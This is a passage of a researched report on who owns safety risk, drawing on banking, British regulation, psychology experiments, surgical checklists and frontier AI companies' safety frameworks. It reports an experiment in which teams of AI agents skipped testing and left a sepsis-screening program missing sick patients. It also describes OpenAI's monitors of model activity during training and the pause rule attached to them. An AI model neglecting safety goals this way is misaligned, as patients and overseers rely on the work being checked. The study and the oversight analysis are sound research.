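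Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but most of that difference disappeared after a fuller adjustment for size. This weakens the case somewhat, because avoiding those securities is what one would most expect of a powerful risk officer.

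The biggest problem is that a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a stronger risk officer. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes permanent differences in caution between banks, but not changes in a bank's caution. To address those changes, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. The results held up. But the US relaxed its restrictions on banks' activities in 1999, which could have changed the business of similar-sized banks as well as their risk management. Ellul and Yerramilli think that risk officers' influence and banks' changing caution both matter and are very difficult to separate.

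The results are weaker evidence about the risk officer alone. Every company in the sample had one by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, so having the post can't explain why some did better in the crisis. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of board oversight, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with board oversight. Over the longer period, neither measure had a statistically significant link with tail risk when they compared each company with itself. The evidence therefore favours combining a senior risk officer with an active, knowledgeable committee over having only one of them.

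Banks also seem to have been slow to learn from losses. Those with the highest tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks afterwards, and did not strengthen it more than the others did. Banks with higher risk-management scores had better share returns during the 2007–08 crisis but not in ordinary years, so investors gave banks little encouragement to improve.

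### Who the risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whether banks' share returns were related to the risk officer's place in the hierarchy. Among 372 North American banks, returns between July 2007 and December 2008 were much the same whether or not a risk officer sat on the executive board.

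Reporting lines seemed to matter much more. In a smaller sample of 85 mostly larger banks, whose shares lost 26% on average, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did about 24 percentage points better than otherwise similar banks. Those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Aebi and colleagues argue that a chief executive focused on growth may not give enough attention to a subordinate's warnings.

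These effects are very large but come from very few banks. Only seven risk officers in the sample reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result considerably. Aebi and colleagues also had no outside event that pushed some banks into one reporting line rather than the other. Their result is consistent with the case for independent safety staff but is too fragile to establish it.

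The study's findings on risk committees are a warning about relying on formal structures alone. Having a committee was associated with worse returns, but each additional meeting it held in a year was associated with better ones. In the main estimate, a bank with a committee had better returns than a similar bank without one only if the committee met more than six times a year. The average committee met about four times. Frequent meetings may be a sign of a board that takes risk seriously, so a bank would not necessarily improve its returns by holding more of them.

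Ellul and Yerramilli counted financial experience on a bank's risk committee as a strength in their index, but Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more financially experienced directors did no better in the crisis, and in some tests did worse. Experienced directors may understand risks better but also be more willing to take them.

The evidence on money is stronger than the evidence on accountable owners. Several unrelated changes in companies' finances affected injuries in the expected direction, whereas much of the evidence on risk officers comes from a single crisis and from arrangements that banks chose for themselves. But the injury studies are less direct evidence. They show the effects of a whole company being short of money or under pressure, and none compares companies that protect their safety budgets with companies that do not.

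### Personal accountability in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 in response to the financial crisis, makes senior people in finance personally answerable to regulators. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

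When judging what is reasonable, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, considers circumstances such as how long the person had been in the job and how much time they had to act (PRA, *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)*, 2026). This protects a manager who inherits a problem in their first week, unless they then leave it alone for two years.

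The PRA describes the regime as "widely regarded" as having made financial firms safer, which is evidence only of its reputation. Its effect is hard to isolate because it applied to all British banks and arrived alongside other post-crisis reforms, such as stricter capital requirements.

The clearest criticism is of the certification part, which covers less senior staff who could still do significant harm. Firms must certify every year that these people are fit for their jobs, which can mean thousands of assessments at a large firm. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 consultation responses and reports that several respondents called the certificate a formality. Many respondents were firms that would save money if the requirement were dropped, but the complaint is plausible because a manager with hundreds of certificates to sign can't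 examine each person closely.

The government and regulators want to halve the burden of the regime while keeping individual accountability. The first changes took effect in April 2026, and two of them affect how clearly a risk has an owner:

- When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm used to have 12 weeks to get a replacement approved. It now has 12 weeks to apply, and regulators have up to three months to decide. An unapproved stand-in could therefore hold the post for nearly six months, although the PRA's median decision time had recently fallen to 28 days. Stand-ins must now meet the same conduct rules as approved managers.
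- Firms can report changes to statements of responsibilities within a six-month window instead of as they happen, so the regulator's record of who answers for what may be out of date.

The PRA refused requests to give firms up to 26 weeks to apply because it thought unfilled roles could leave gaps in accountability and that a longer period might become normal.

The larger changes need legislation. The government plans to remove the certification rules and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from statute, which would let regulators write lighter versions. Firms could also appoint some senior managers without prior approval, though those managers' duties would not change. Some respondents warned that fewer senior posts in the regime could leave gaps or overload the people in the remaining posts. Law firm HFW's briefing *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that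 the government has included the changes in its financial services legislation.

### From common harms to catastrophes

A direct study of rare catastrophes would need an enormous sample. Suppose 100 companies each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, and 50 of them appoint an accountable owner who halves the risk. Over 20 years, the expected number of catastrophes would be 1 among the 50 companies without an accountable owner and 0.5 among the 50 with one. Nobody could distinguish that difference from luck, even though the owners had halved the risk.

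Injury rates are a poor measure of catastrophic risk, as Texas City showed. The most common causes of injury in the United States are contact with objects, falls and overexertion. Injury rates are more useful as evidence of how managers behave, because a manager who is short of money may postpone maintenance of both a guard rail and a pressure valve.

Cohn and Wardlaw also cite two studies that found more serious accidents at airlines with thinner profit margins, and one that found more deaths at Chinese coal-mining companies with more debt. These studies cover few companies or a single industry, but they make it less likely that financial pressure affects only minor injuries.

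Tail risk at banks is also less extreme than it sounds. The measure covers the worst 5% of trading days, or about one day a month, so it mostly captures routine bad days. The crisis results are closer to a real catastrophe, but all the banks went through the same one, so a risk officer who was good at spotting bad mortgages might have missed a different danger.

Workplace injuries and disasters also differ in who pays for the harm. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs a company about $99,000, partly because workers want higher wages for dangerous jobs, though they stress that the figure is very rough. Companies under pressure seem to let injuries rise even at that cost. They may have even less reason to prevent a disaster that mainly harms outsiders, unless they expect regulators, courts or customers to make them pay for it.

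## Experiments on accountability, checklists and shared responsibility

Banks choose their own risk officers, whereas in an experiment the researchers, not the participants, decide who faces a danger alone, who faces it in a group and who will have to explain a decision afterwards.

### When several people know about a problem

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and begging for help until the microphone cut out after about two minutes. The students could not tell what any other listener was doing.

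| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported the seizure before the microphone cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané explained this as diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less pressure to act because others could act instead. The students who did nothing were usually concerned, and many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Those in the larger groups said the other listeners had made no difference to them. A manager who asks staff whether they would report a danger may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

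The victim cares less about each listener than about whether anyone at all helps. If each of n listeners has a probability P of reporting the seizure, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

By the time the microphone cut out, the calculated chance that at least one listener had reported the seizure was 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. But the larger group was slower to respond. After 45 seconds, about half of lone listeners had reported the seizure, while nobody who believed that four others were listening had done so. In a company with a fixed launch date, a similar delay could mean a warning arrives after the release.

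Later research confirmed the bystander effect but found it weaker in dangerous situations. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, cites a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found an average reduction in helping of about a third of a standard deviation. In one experiment, described by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with a companion. When he was large, and the situation therefore more dangerous, the figures were 44% and 40%.

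In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched security footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during 90.9% of them, and each extra bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. This is compatible with the 1968 result, because a big crowd can contain several helpers even if each person is less willing to help.

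People in a street can see both the fight and each other. A hazard inside a company is often more like the seizure, because staff are unsure how serious it is and can't see whether a colleague is already dealing with it. A named owner is therefore probably more useful for ambiguous dangers, such as a slightly odd test result, than for obvious ones.

### How to judge an owner

An owner who knows a problem is hers may act sooner, but she may still decide badly. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when having to justify a decision reduces bias, has no effect or increases bias. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps if people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know,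 and if they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) sets out the reasoning behind these conditions. People who know what their audience thinks can simply agree with it. Those who don't know have to anticipate objections, which makes them more self-critical. People who have already committed to a position put their effort into defending it.

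The head of safeguards at the invented company could meet all of these situations. If the chief executive has said he wants to launch in September, her easiest course is to find reasons why a September launch is safe. Outside reviewers with no known preference would give her more reason to look for flaws in her own argument. But if she has already assured the board that the model is safe, a bad result in the last week of testing threatens her credibility, and she may defend that assurance even to neutral reviewers.

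*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment with working advertising staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led even these experienced staff to stress whatever the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information.

#### Sticking with a failing course

By the time a model reaches its decision gate, the person in charge has often approved months of earlier work on it. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to stop decision makers from putting more money into a losing project. Three worked best:

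- making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision maker
- setting a minimum target in advance and changing course if the project missed it
- judging people on how they made the decision (process accountability), not on how it turned out (outcome accountability)

Holding people accountable for outcomes tended to make them invest more in the losing project. One explanation is that someone who expects blame for a loss has a reason to gamble on reversing it.

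These results are less secure than their frequent use in management advice suggests. Other researchers repeated the accountability test with very similar materials, then again with more participants and stronger instructions, and found that neither kind of accountability had an effect. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, likewise found in two experiments that neither kind reduced people's excessive dislike of losses. Even the idea that personal responsibility makes people cling to failing projects is in some doubt. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports no sign of this effect among 365 participants, while *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for it.

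Some further evidence supports setting targets in advance, mainly when they come from a well-informed outside source. In an experiment on new products, managers distorted the information they received to make a launch look more successful than it was. A stopping rule they had set for themselves made little difference, but a well-informed rule from an outside source reduced both the distortion and the tendency to carry on. In *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) also found conditional support, in a working organisation, for giving later decisions to someone who did not make the first one.

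This suggests that, before the results arrive, someone outside the launch team should help set the limit that would stop a release. Ideally, the person who approves the release should not be the one who promised it. The company should also tell the safety owner in advance that it will examine what evidence she looked for and how she dealt with contrary results. The "reasonable steps" test in Britain's Senior Managers Regime is close to this kind of process accountability.

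If a company judges only the process, an owner can produce an excellent file and still run useless tests, a form of means–ends decoupling. The company should also look at outcomes across many decisions, because one bad outcome may be bad luck but five probably reflect how the owner decides.

### Surgical checklists as a decision gate

Hospitals perform enough operations to compare deaths with and without a formal check, which no spacecraft builder or AI company can do. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* explains that the surgical team uses it to confirm aloud that they have completed basic steps for safe anaesthesia, infection prevention and teamwork. The checklist is a small decision gate, and a weak one because the team checks its own work and needs no outside approval.

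The largest body of data comes from Scotland, where hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme. Ramsay and colleagues (2019) analysed about 3.6 million hospital admissions before the change and 1.8 million after it. They linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and 0.019 points a year afterwards.

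The checklist study was a before-and-after comparison, not a true experiment. Non-surgical patients showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general probably does not explain the result. But other parts of the safety programme could also have helped surgical patients, and the study cannot separate their effects from the checklist's.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes two randomised trials. In one, Chaudhary and colleagues in India randomly assigned 700 patients to have operations with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound problems were less common with the checklist, but the total complication rate was no lower. The surgical teams knew which group each patient was in, and surgeons who had used the checklist might well have remembered its steps in later operations without it, which would make the checklist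 look less useful than it was.

In a trial with a sample of 4,475, two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist one surgical specialty at a time, in random order. Total complications fell significantly, but deaths did not. The trial was probably too small to show whether the checklist reduces deaths. If 1% of patients die without the checklist and it prevents a fifth of those deaths, two groups of 2,200 patients would have about 22 and 18 deaths, a difference that could easily be chance.

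Staff did not comply with the checklist in 25.6% of the Norwegian operations that were supposed to use it, and the analysis left those operations out. Nobody recorded why. If teams tended to skip the checklist when they were rushed or the case was difficult, the remaining operations were easier, which would make the checklist look more effective than it was. But the checklist group also had more emergency operations, which would have the opposite effect. Either way, the trial is better evidence of the effect of using the checklist than of the effect of a hospital requiring it.

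That distinction may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues (2017), in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, acknowledge that introducing checklists across whole populations has had uneven results and argue that surgical teams must change how they behave. They developed a twelve-part programme for South Carolina hospitals, in which each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. The programme is not a randomised test of how to introduce a checklist. Hospitals joined voluntarily, so those that took part may have been more willing or able to improve than the rest.

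Testing whether a gate works is harder once the gate is compulsory. Norway now requires the surgical checklist in every operating room, so a later trial there, *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*, could only test the effect of adding further checklists. The trial also did not randomise the order in which departments adopted them. An organisation that wants to know whether a gate works should plan the comparison before making the gate mandatory everywhere.

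### Teams of AI agents

Checklist trials test a decision gate but not a named owner. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested both, along with several other arrangements, on teams of AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, edit files and pass work to other agents. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers who could not message one another. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

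One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even if a program treated only those 27 and discharged the other 73, the average cost would be $1,445. The task therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed rather than their programming skill.

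A second task was to recommend 50 news articles when the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. The table shows how much each change raised the safety score above the ordinary team's, averaged across the five models. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis (percentage points) | News (percentage points) |
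|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |

The gap between teams and single agents varied widely around these averages, depending on the model. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview, the most capable model, scored about 59 points lower as a team than as a single agent, while Sonnet 4.6 scored about one point lower. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company that tested only one agent could not have predicted how a team would behave.

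The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between a single agent and a team on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. The evidence on causes is weaker than the evidence on the effects of the arrangements, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours. They also used another AI model to identify the behaviours from transcripts, and told it how each run had ended.

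Several remedies did not reliably help. In some teams, a decision gate required a reviewer to approve each part before its programmer could finish. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close it either, which is consistent with the idea that when everyone shares a responsibility, no particular person holds it.

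The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file, whoever had written it. The experiment therefore supports giving an owner both responsibility and authority, but cannot show whether naming an owner alone would have helped. Adding a safety lead helped little on average in the news task, and did not help one older model in the sepsis task. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical conduct score of one model's teams above the single agent's.

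People may not respond in the same way. The agents probably ignored problems outside their own part of the work because developers train them to follow instructions closely, whereas Darley and Latané's students wanted to help but feared making fools of themselves. The agents also had no bonus to lose and no manager to please. A human safety lead may hesitate to rewrite a colleague's work or delay a launch because she has to keep working with the people she annoys. The findings apply more directly to companies that give software work to teams of AI agents, although Srinivasan and colleagues have tested only Anthropic's models.

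## What AI developers' frameworks and the law require

Frontier safety frameworks were voluntary for their first few years. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that don't follow their published frameworks, and New York and Illinois will add their own rules in 2027. So the exact wording of the frameworks now matters more, especially where a company states who owns a severe risk, what resources that person gets and who can stop a release.

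### Anthropic: two people decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, gives the role of accountable owner to a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties include:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy
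- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources"
- dealing with reports that someone may have broken it
- deciding how to interpret it in unclear cases

The power to approve models gives the officer real authority. The policy does much less to secure the officer's resources, because it sets no budget or staffing level and has no procedure for a shortfall. If the officer thinks testing needs 30 people and the company provides 20, the officer's main remedy is to refuse to approve the next model, which is a drastic response to a staffing dispute. The policy also does not require the officer to be an executive, to do the job full time or to stay out of research and product management.

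Anthropic bases its decisions on a Risk Report, which its experts draft and colleagues check for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans that depend on it can go ahead. Requiring both to approve seems to give the officer a veto, although the policy doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. The requirement also departs from the British government's rule that each decision should have only one accountable person. A second signature is a useful check on the chief executive, but each signatory may rely on the other to have read the evidence closely.

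#### When the board has to approve

The chief executive and the officer normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they have decided. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as an independent body whose members hold no shares in the company. But the board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk" plays a major part in the case for going ahead.

Marginal risk is the danger that one company's model adds to the danger rivals already create. Suppose a model would raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.8 percentage points if it were the only one of its kind, but by 0.1 points if similar models were already on sale. The company can truthfully call its contribution small, but if every company reasons this way, the total risk can become large without anyone approving it. Anthropic therefore has good reason to refer this argument to more senior decision-makers.

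Anthropic's trigger for board approval is the type of argument used to justify a risk, whereas the US military's trigger is the size of the risk. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer could therefore accept a large risk without board approval if they justified it by the model's benefits and relied little on comparisons with rivals. The policy also does not specify who judges whether marginal risk played a "major" part.

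The trust gained further powers in April 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), it can now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings. It has less control over the policy itself, because the chief executive and the officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

#### Reports and releases follow different timetables

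Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis at the time. For a model that only its own staff use, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so staff could have been using it for weeks before the analysis appears. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic has to discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

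This review happens after internal deployment, so it can't serve as a decision gate for it. The officer must still approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, which may fill the gap, but outsiders would not see that approval at the time. One argument for the slower timetable is that when Anthropic tested models every three months, it found that teams were concentrating on frequent tests rather than better ones.

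Outside review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the danger. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains the doubling. For example, if progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by nine each year, twice that pace would multiply it by about 81, because two years of progress would happen in one. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and acknowledges that it has been hard to define.

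Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism of the company. They receive the report within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board and trust review the report.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures. By design, the check does not cover whether the procedures achieved anything, so it would not detect means–ends decoupling.

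Anthropic's own staff provide another check. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. Until July, everyone with ordinary security clearance was supposed to receive it, but Anthropic narrowed this because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Anyone can report a possible breach anonymously, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. If each of the 200 readers independently had a 1% chance of reporting a serious flaw, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The true figure could be lower, because the bystander experiments suggest that people may feel less need to speak up when they know 199 others have the same report.

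#### A roadmap to win resources

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates. The company says managers find it hard to give some safety work enough staff and attention, because that work requires sacrifices from several teams and conflicts with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It hopes public goals will force managers to provide both. Anthropic promises to report whether it meets each goal, and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to meet it.

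A dated goal is a sensible response to the problem in the multitask model because it makes part of the safety work measurable. But it secures resources only indirectly, because a manager short of engineers can let the date slip and explain why.

How much a goal achieves also depends on how it defines success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a demanding goal to become, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders in its "bug bounty" programme, who earn rewards for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic completed the goal in October 2026 after comparing its automated system's findings with the outsiders'. Another goal, to launch ambitious security research projects, was much easier to meet because Anthropic only had to start them. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones in April,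 once the projects were under way.

Critics disagree about how much this constrains the company, particularly since the February 2026 rewrite also dropped a pledge to pause development if safety fell too far behind (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. In GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers welcome the roadmap and the Risk Reports but point out that they rest largely on self-reporting. They also argue that a company should be honest about its constraints and not retain promises it won't follow in practice.

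I think thezvi's description is too sweeping for the governance rules, which are firm about who must approve what. The description fits the resources better, because the roadmap's goals are explicitly not "hard commitments".

The policy does still contain promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
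| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

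Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. A gate that depends on clear evidence about a rival's secret work may rarely lead to a pause. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

### OpenAI: one person decides

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, concentrates authority more than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the following steps for a new model:

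1. Staff run automated tests that have warning scores fixed in advance, and summarise the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability, or asks for deeper research.
3. If the model has reached such a level, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains.
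4. The group recommends deployment, further tests, or stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

The framework has two danger levels. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The requirement during development matters for internal deployment because it can stop a model long before it is released to customers.

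The person who decides on release must also provide the resources for the framework, including extra work on safeguards. This makes it clear whom to blame. It also prevents the problem faced by the hypothetical head of safeguards, who was responsible for a promise but couldn't get the testers she needed. The weakness is that the framework has no equivalent of the separate funding for NASA's technical authorities.

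The advisory group also depends on the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, and members serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. Short terms can bring in people who have not already approved earlier work, but they also make it easy to drop someone who objects too often. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. This prevents a small committee from blocking a launch indefinitely by never finishing its review, but it also means the group's only real power is to persuade.

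The board is the check on the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them. The framework does not require the board to approve anything in advance, so a reversal may come too late if the model's weights are already public.

OpenAI sets conditions on its use of the marginal risk argument. It allows itself to reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's extra protection in this situation is to require more senior approval, which a company could combine with OpenAI's conditions.

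#### Computing power as a condition of the work

The most concrete link between a safety commitment and resources at either company appears in a separate OpenAI announcement. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes new automatic monitoring for some of OpenAI's most capable models during training or testing. The monitors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine what the model has been doing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

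Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine". That overstates it, because OpenAI's figure covers only the monitored work, and the share varies a lot between tasks. It is still a lot of computing power for oversight. A research team cannot easily divert it, because OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at or above a certain capability uses tools in trial-and-error training or an evaluation. A team without computing power for the monitors shouldn't start the run. This protects the computing power better than a general promise of sufficient funding, though OpenAI can still change the requirement.

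The monitoring also includes a decision gate. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas some people who worked on Starliner remembered it falling on those who wanted to stop. A named duty officer might make the rule more reliable, since three teams could each wait for another to act.

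OpenAI's framework has been slower to change. It states that OpenAI had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the document before reaching that level. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 18 August, it was still promising to revise the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), which is closer to a series of gates than a single check at release.

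#### The document written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go further than the law requires.

Under the legal document, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until it has added enough protection. OpenAI must also record why it considers a risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning, so that the next person to review the model can check whether the reasons still hold.

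The document is much less specific about ownership. It makes OpenAI's American operating company responsible for complying with California's law, and an Irish subsidiary responsible in the EU, where the subsidiary's directors oversee the risks. It doesn't make any individual responsible, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for detail on who approves deployments. It also doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular level of staff, money or computing power.

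OpenAI has a more formal process for changing the document. Several executives and the Safety Advisory Group can propose updates, and the legal department manages them. The board committee and the Irish directors see any material change. OpenAI must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It also reassesses the document at least once a year.

Regulation seems to have widened the list of risks that need an owner. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework excludes persuasion, on the grounds that it doesn't meet the company's criteria for severe harm. OpenAI's document for regulators includes "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks specified in the European Commission's code. OpenAI has not yet developed levels for measuring this risk and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

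### Four other developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) published frameworks in 2025 that divide the work in quite different ways:

| Developer | Who owns the risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No single named post. Internal safety councils share oversight | Company governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, review and approve the response to a dangerous capability |
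| Microsoft | The executives in charge of its AI governance programme | Those executives or their delegates, after a written recommendation |
| Meta | Research and product teams assess the remaining risk | A leadership team approves the release, or asks for more tests or safeguards |
| xAI | It intends to name an owner for each major risk, such as cyberattacks | The framework does not identify a final decision maker |

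Microsoft's arrangement is the closest to OpenAI's, with executives deciding after they receive a recommendation. Google's councils can bring more expertise to a decision than one person could, but they make it harder to say afterwards who should answer for it. xAI has the clearest idea of giving each risk its own owner, and naming one person for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks would suit the different expertise these require. But owners who cannot stop a release may have little influence over it. None of the four frameworks protects a stated amount of money, staff or computing power.

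These texts change often. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that in September 2026 Google raised its security level for three types of dangerous capability and added levels that it tracks below some of its existing danger thresholds. These earlier warnings should give a risk's owner more time to find testers and build safeguards before a launch is close.

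### How the documents score

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in other hazardous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process.

The overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Among other gaps, many companies had not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specified a capability level at which they would pause development.

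On governance, the companies scored highest on rules for deciding whether to go ahead and much lower on ownership. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, so at least seven of the 12 companies scored zero. A likely reason is that a company can describe a decision process without changing anyone's job, but a senior risk officer needs a salary, staff and some of another executive's authority.

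The researchers assessed only what the frameworks contained, so a company with a low score may still have a capable risk officer or the relevant process. Another company could score well for a post that has little influence. The study also predates the 2026 versions of the frameworks. A new assessment would have to consider, for example, Anthropic's new reports and roadmap and the weaker commitments that accompanied them.

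The totals also depend on how the criteria are weighted. A company with a very strong decision gate but no internal auditor may have a poor average even though the gate would stop a dangerous release. The scores on individual criteria are therefore more useful than the totals for judging whether a particular commitment is likely to survive.

### Commitment 8 of the EU code

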